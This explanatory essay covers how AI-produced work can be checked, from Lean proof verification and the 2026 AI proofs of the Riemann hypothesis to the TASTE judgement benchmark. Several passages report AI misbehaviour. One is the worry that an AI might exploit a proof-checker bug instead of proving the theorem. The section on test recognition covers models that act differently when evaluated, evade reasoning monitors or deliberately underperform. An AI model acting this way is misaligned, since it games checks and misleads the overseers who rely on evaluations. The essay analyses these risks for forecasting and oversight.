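Suppose somebody has to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. The obvious method is to try the prime numbers in order. The first 22, from 2 to 79, do not divide it, but the next one, 83, does. A cleverer person might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) straight away. Whichever method was used, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

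The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors widens as the number gets longer. In 2020 researchers used about 2,700 processor-years to factor a 250-digit number, but a laptop can check the answer by multiplying the two factors in far less than a second.

Checking work isn't always easier than doing it. Confirming that a chess move is the best one available requires searching through the alternatives, which is most of the work of finding the move. A programmer can quickly confirm each security flaw on a list, but may never be able to confirm that the list is complete.

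### What a proof checker confirms

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that experts would find obvious, and mistakes can hide in the gaps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces how much mathematicians must recheck by hand. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This checking takes no mathematical insight, so the kernel can check a proof that is far too hard for it to find.

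Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A short version in Lean looks right but lets a, b and c be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept the proof. For example, if the statement covered only exponents divisible by four, an argument that Fermat himself found would be enough to prove it.

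A person therefore has to read the formal statement, which can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra theorem with a famously long proof. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it.

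The kernel can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that some people began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an AI system do this in Lean unless someone told it to.

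Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, since two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A fault in the software used to build con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into another programming language.

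### The AI mathematics of 2026

AI systems produced enough new mathematics in 2026 to test all this on real work. The easiest result to check was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the AI model Fable helped find by July. The conjecture is that other polynomials can undo a function built from polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. To refute it, someone has to compute one determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the function.

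In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Of the year's results, it is the closest to factoring 8051, where checking that 83 × 97 is correct is easier than finding the two factors. Someone can confirm that the counterexample works without knowing why it exists, and the reason it exists is the part that needs explaining.

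The unit distance problem took more expertise. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the argument and published a simpler version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their version shows that some arbitrarily large sets of points have at least this many pairs:

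pairs ≥ n^(1 + ε), with ε ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁸

The mathematicians had to check this by following the reasoning. They could not draw the points, because the formula guarantees ten times as many pairs as points only when n has more than 10³⁷ digits. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked because he knew the relevant number theory, wrote that it did not take him long to be convinced. Timothy Gowers, one of the most distinguished of the nine, said he lacked the background to assess the details.

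In this case, experts did come to understand the work. They found that the model had made part of the argument harder than necessary, and Will Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used several. Thomas Bloom thought the proof taught mathematicians something about the problem, mainly that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected. He added that the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

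Nine experts can't give that much attention to every result. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

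Even among the papers with code, Xena counted around 38 whose code never states the main theorem. One of these claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not said otherwise. By mid-November nobody had run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which means that the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the similar-looking determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions in Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean can therefore check the proofs before experts have followed the argument. By early December, experts had had less than two weeks to study it.

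### A proof that came before the explanation

The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper explaining the argument.

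A person has to read only a tiny part of the code to know what it proves. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is one half. The statement comes from Lean's standard mathematical library, and experts had vetted it long before there was a proof.

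Machines do the other checks. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, which rules out its proving an easier theorem instead. Several checkers then accepted the proof itself. One of them, Con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

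The Lean community declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, one day after its release. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of a result this significant.

People have been slower to understand the proof. Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics in it when he released it. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright.

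On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six checkers had accepted it by the next day. A week later *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one essential estimate unproved. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Experts therefore knew within a day that the hypothesis was true, but they were still working out why it was true two weeks later.

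In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that AI proofs like the Riemann one do not qualify. Their definition doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, since a statement can follow from the axioms even if nobody understands the steps. But their complaint matters to a forecaster, because if nobody understands how a system solved a problem, it is hard to say which other problems it could solve in the same way.

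### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

People can sometimes learn from a machine that is better than they are. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept an idea only if it was uncommon in human games and a weaker version of the program played better after studying examples of it.

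Four leading grandmasters then went through three stages:

1. They tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated several of the ideas.
2. They saw AlphaZero's choices in those positions.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn some things from a superhuman system that no human had discovered. But each player saw only 12 to 16 positions per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices.

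The researchers had discarded ideas that the weaker program could not learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players. The grandmasters were also closer to AlphaZero's level than most people are. A beginner shown the same moves would probably have learned very little from them.

### Work that has no checker

Most of what people want from a superintelligence can't be checked like a proof, because claims such as "this treatment is worth trying" or "this system is safe" have no formal statement that a program could check. If 5,600 lines of definitions are hard to confirm in algebra, where every term has an exact meaning, a definition of safety would be much harder to confirm. People have to use judgement instead, which is one reason for the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended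 tasks.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

Guessing between two options gives 50% agreement on average. Agreement on 60% of 92 pairs means about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If several models were all guessing, the best of them would reach 55 more often than that, so even this modest result is uncertain. Newer models did not improve on it. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance in November, and Astra did worse. Yet Astra is very good at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

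The human figure is also a problem. If people disagree with the experts' labels on nearly one pair in four, the labels are an imprecise standard, and a system with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. An examiner who looked only at the score could not tell this system from one with poor judgement. The Riemann proof did not have this problem, because Lean would have accepted a correct proof from anyone.

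The results from *TASTE* are a reason for caution about solving this problem by having AI systems judge one another. They also weaken Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview often suggested better next steps than its researchers had chosen, since the judge was another Claude model.

### Systems that recognize a test

Judgement gets harder still if a system can tell when somebody is examining it. In a safety test, examiners watch how a system behaves in a few staged situations and infer how it will behave in real ones, which assumes that the system treats both alike. Checking a proof requires no such assumption, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author expected anyone to check it.

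Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will treat 200 out of 1,000 as real and misbehave in about ten, so the examiners will measure a rate of 1%. If a later version recognizes 98% of tests, it will misbehave about once, and the measured rate will be 0.1%. The new version will look ten times safer although its behaviour in real tasks hasn't changed.

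According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good result from Astra is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a model that could not tell a test from real use, though this does not prove that Astra behaves worse in real use. Examiners can also count only the signs they notice.

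Tests of ability have the opposite problem. A system that recognized that it was being tested could deliberately do worse than it was able to, which would make its score too low. Nobody can fake a correct proof of a hard theorem, but a system that fails to produce one might still have been able to.

### From finished work to the next system

A checked result establishes a minimum level of capability. Since an AI system has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can reasonably claim that the problem was beyond people working with AI. Later systems should be able to do comparable work unless developers give up some ability along the way. Forecasters get the same kind of lower bound from human experts, but this one is firmer because the work exists.

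It's harder to tell from a finished proof how difficult it was. The Riemann proof was shortened by more than 99% in five days, so its original length of 17 million lines was a poor guide to its difficulty. Gowers suggests measuring a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He thought the unit distance disproof needed only a few, such as "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He therefore guessed that AI might have an advantage at certain styles of problem but was not about to overtake mathematicians in general. He also bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to explain away.

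Published successes also leave out the failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model made progress on 372, or about 9%. A reader who saw only the 722 manuscripts could have thought the model solves nearly everything. Even a reader who knew about the other roughly 3,600 problems would still have had to guess which of them the next model could solve.

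Experts who judged AI proofs well could not always predict when AI would find them. On 16 April Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of ten leading Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but he did not expect the progress that came a month later. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI's abilities. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks after the podcast, and as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.

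People remember misses like these better than correct forecasts, and Gowers's bet turned out well. But Tao had studied the Jacobian counterexample closely only three months before the podcast. His error suggests that even an excellent judge of AI's finished proofs can fail to predict what it will do next. In fields without a proof checker, a forecaster may not even be able to tell what AI has already done.
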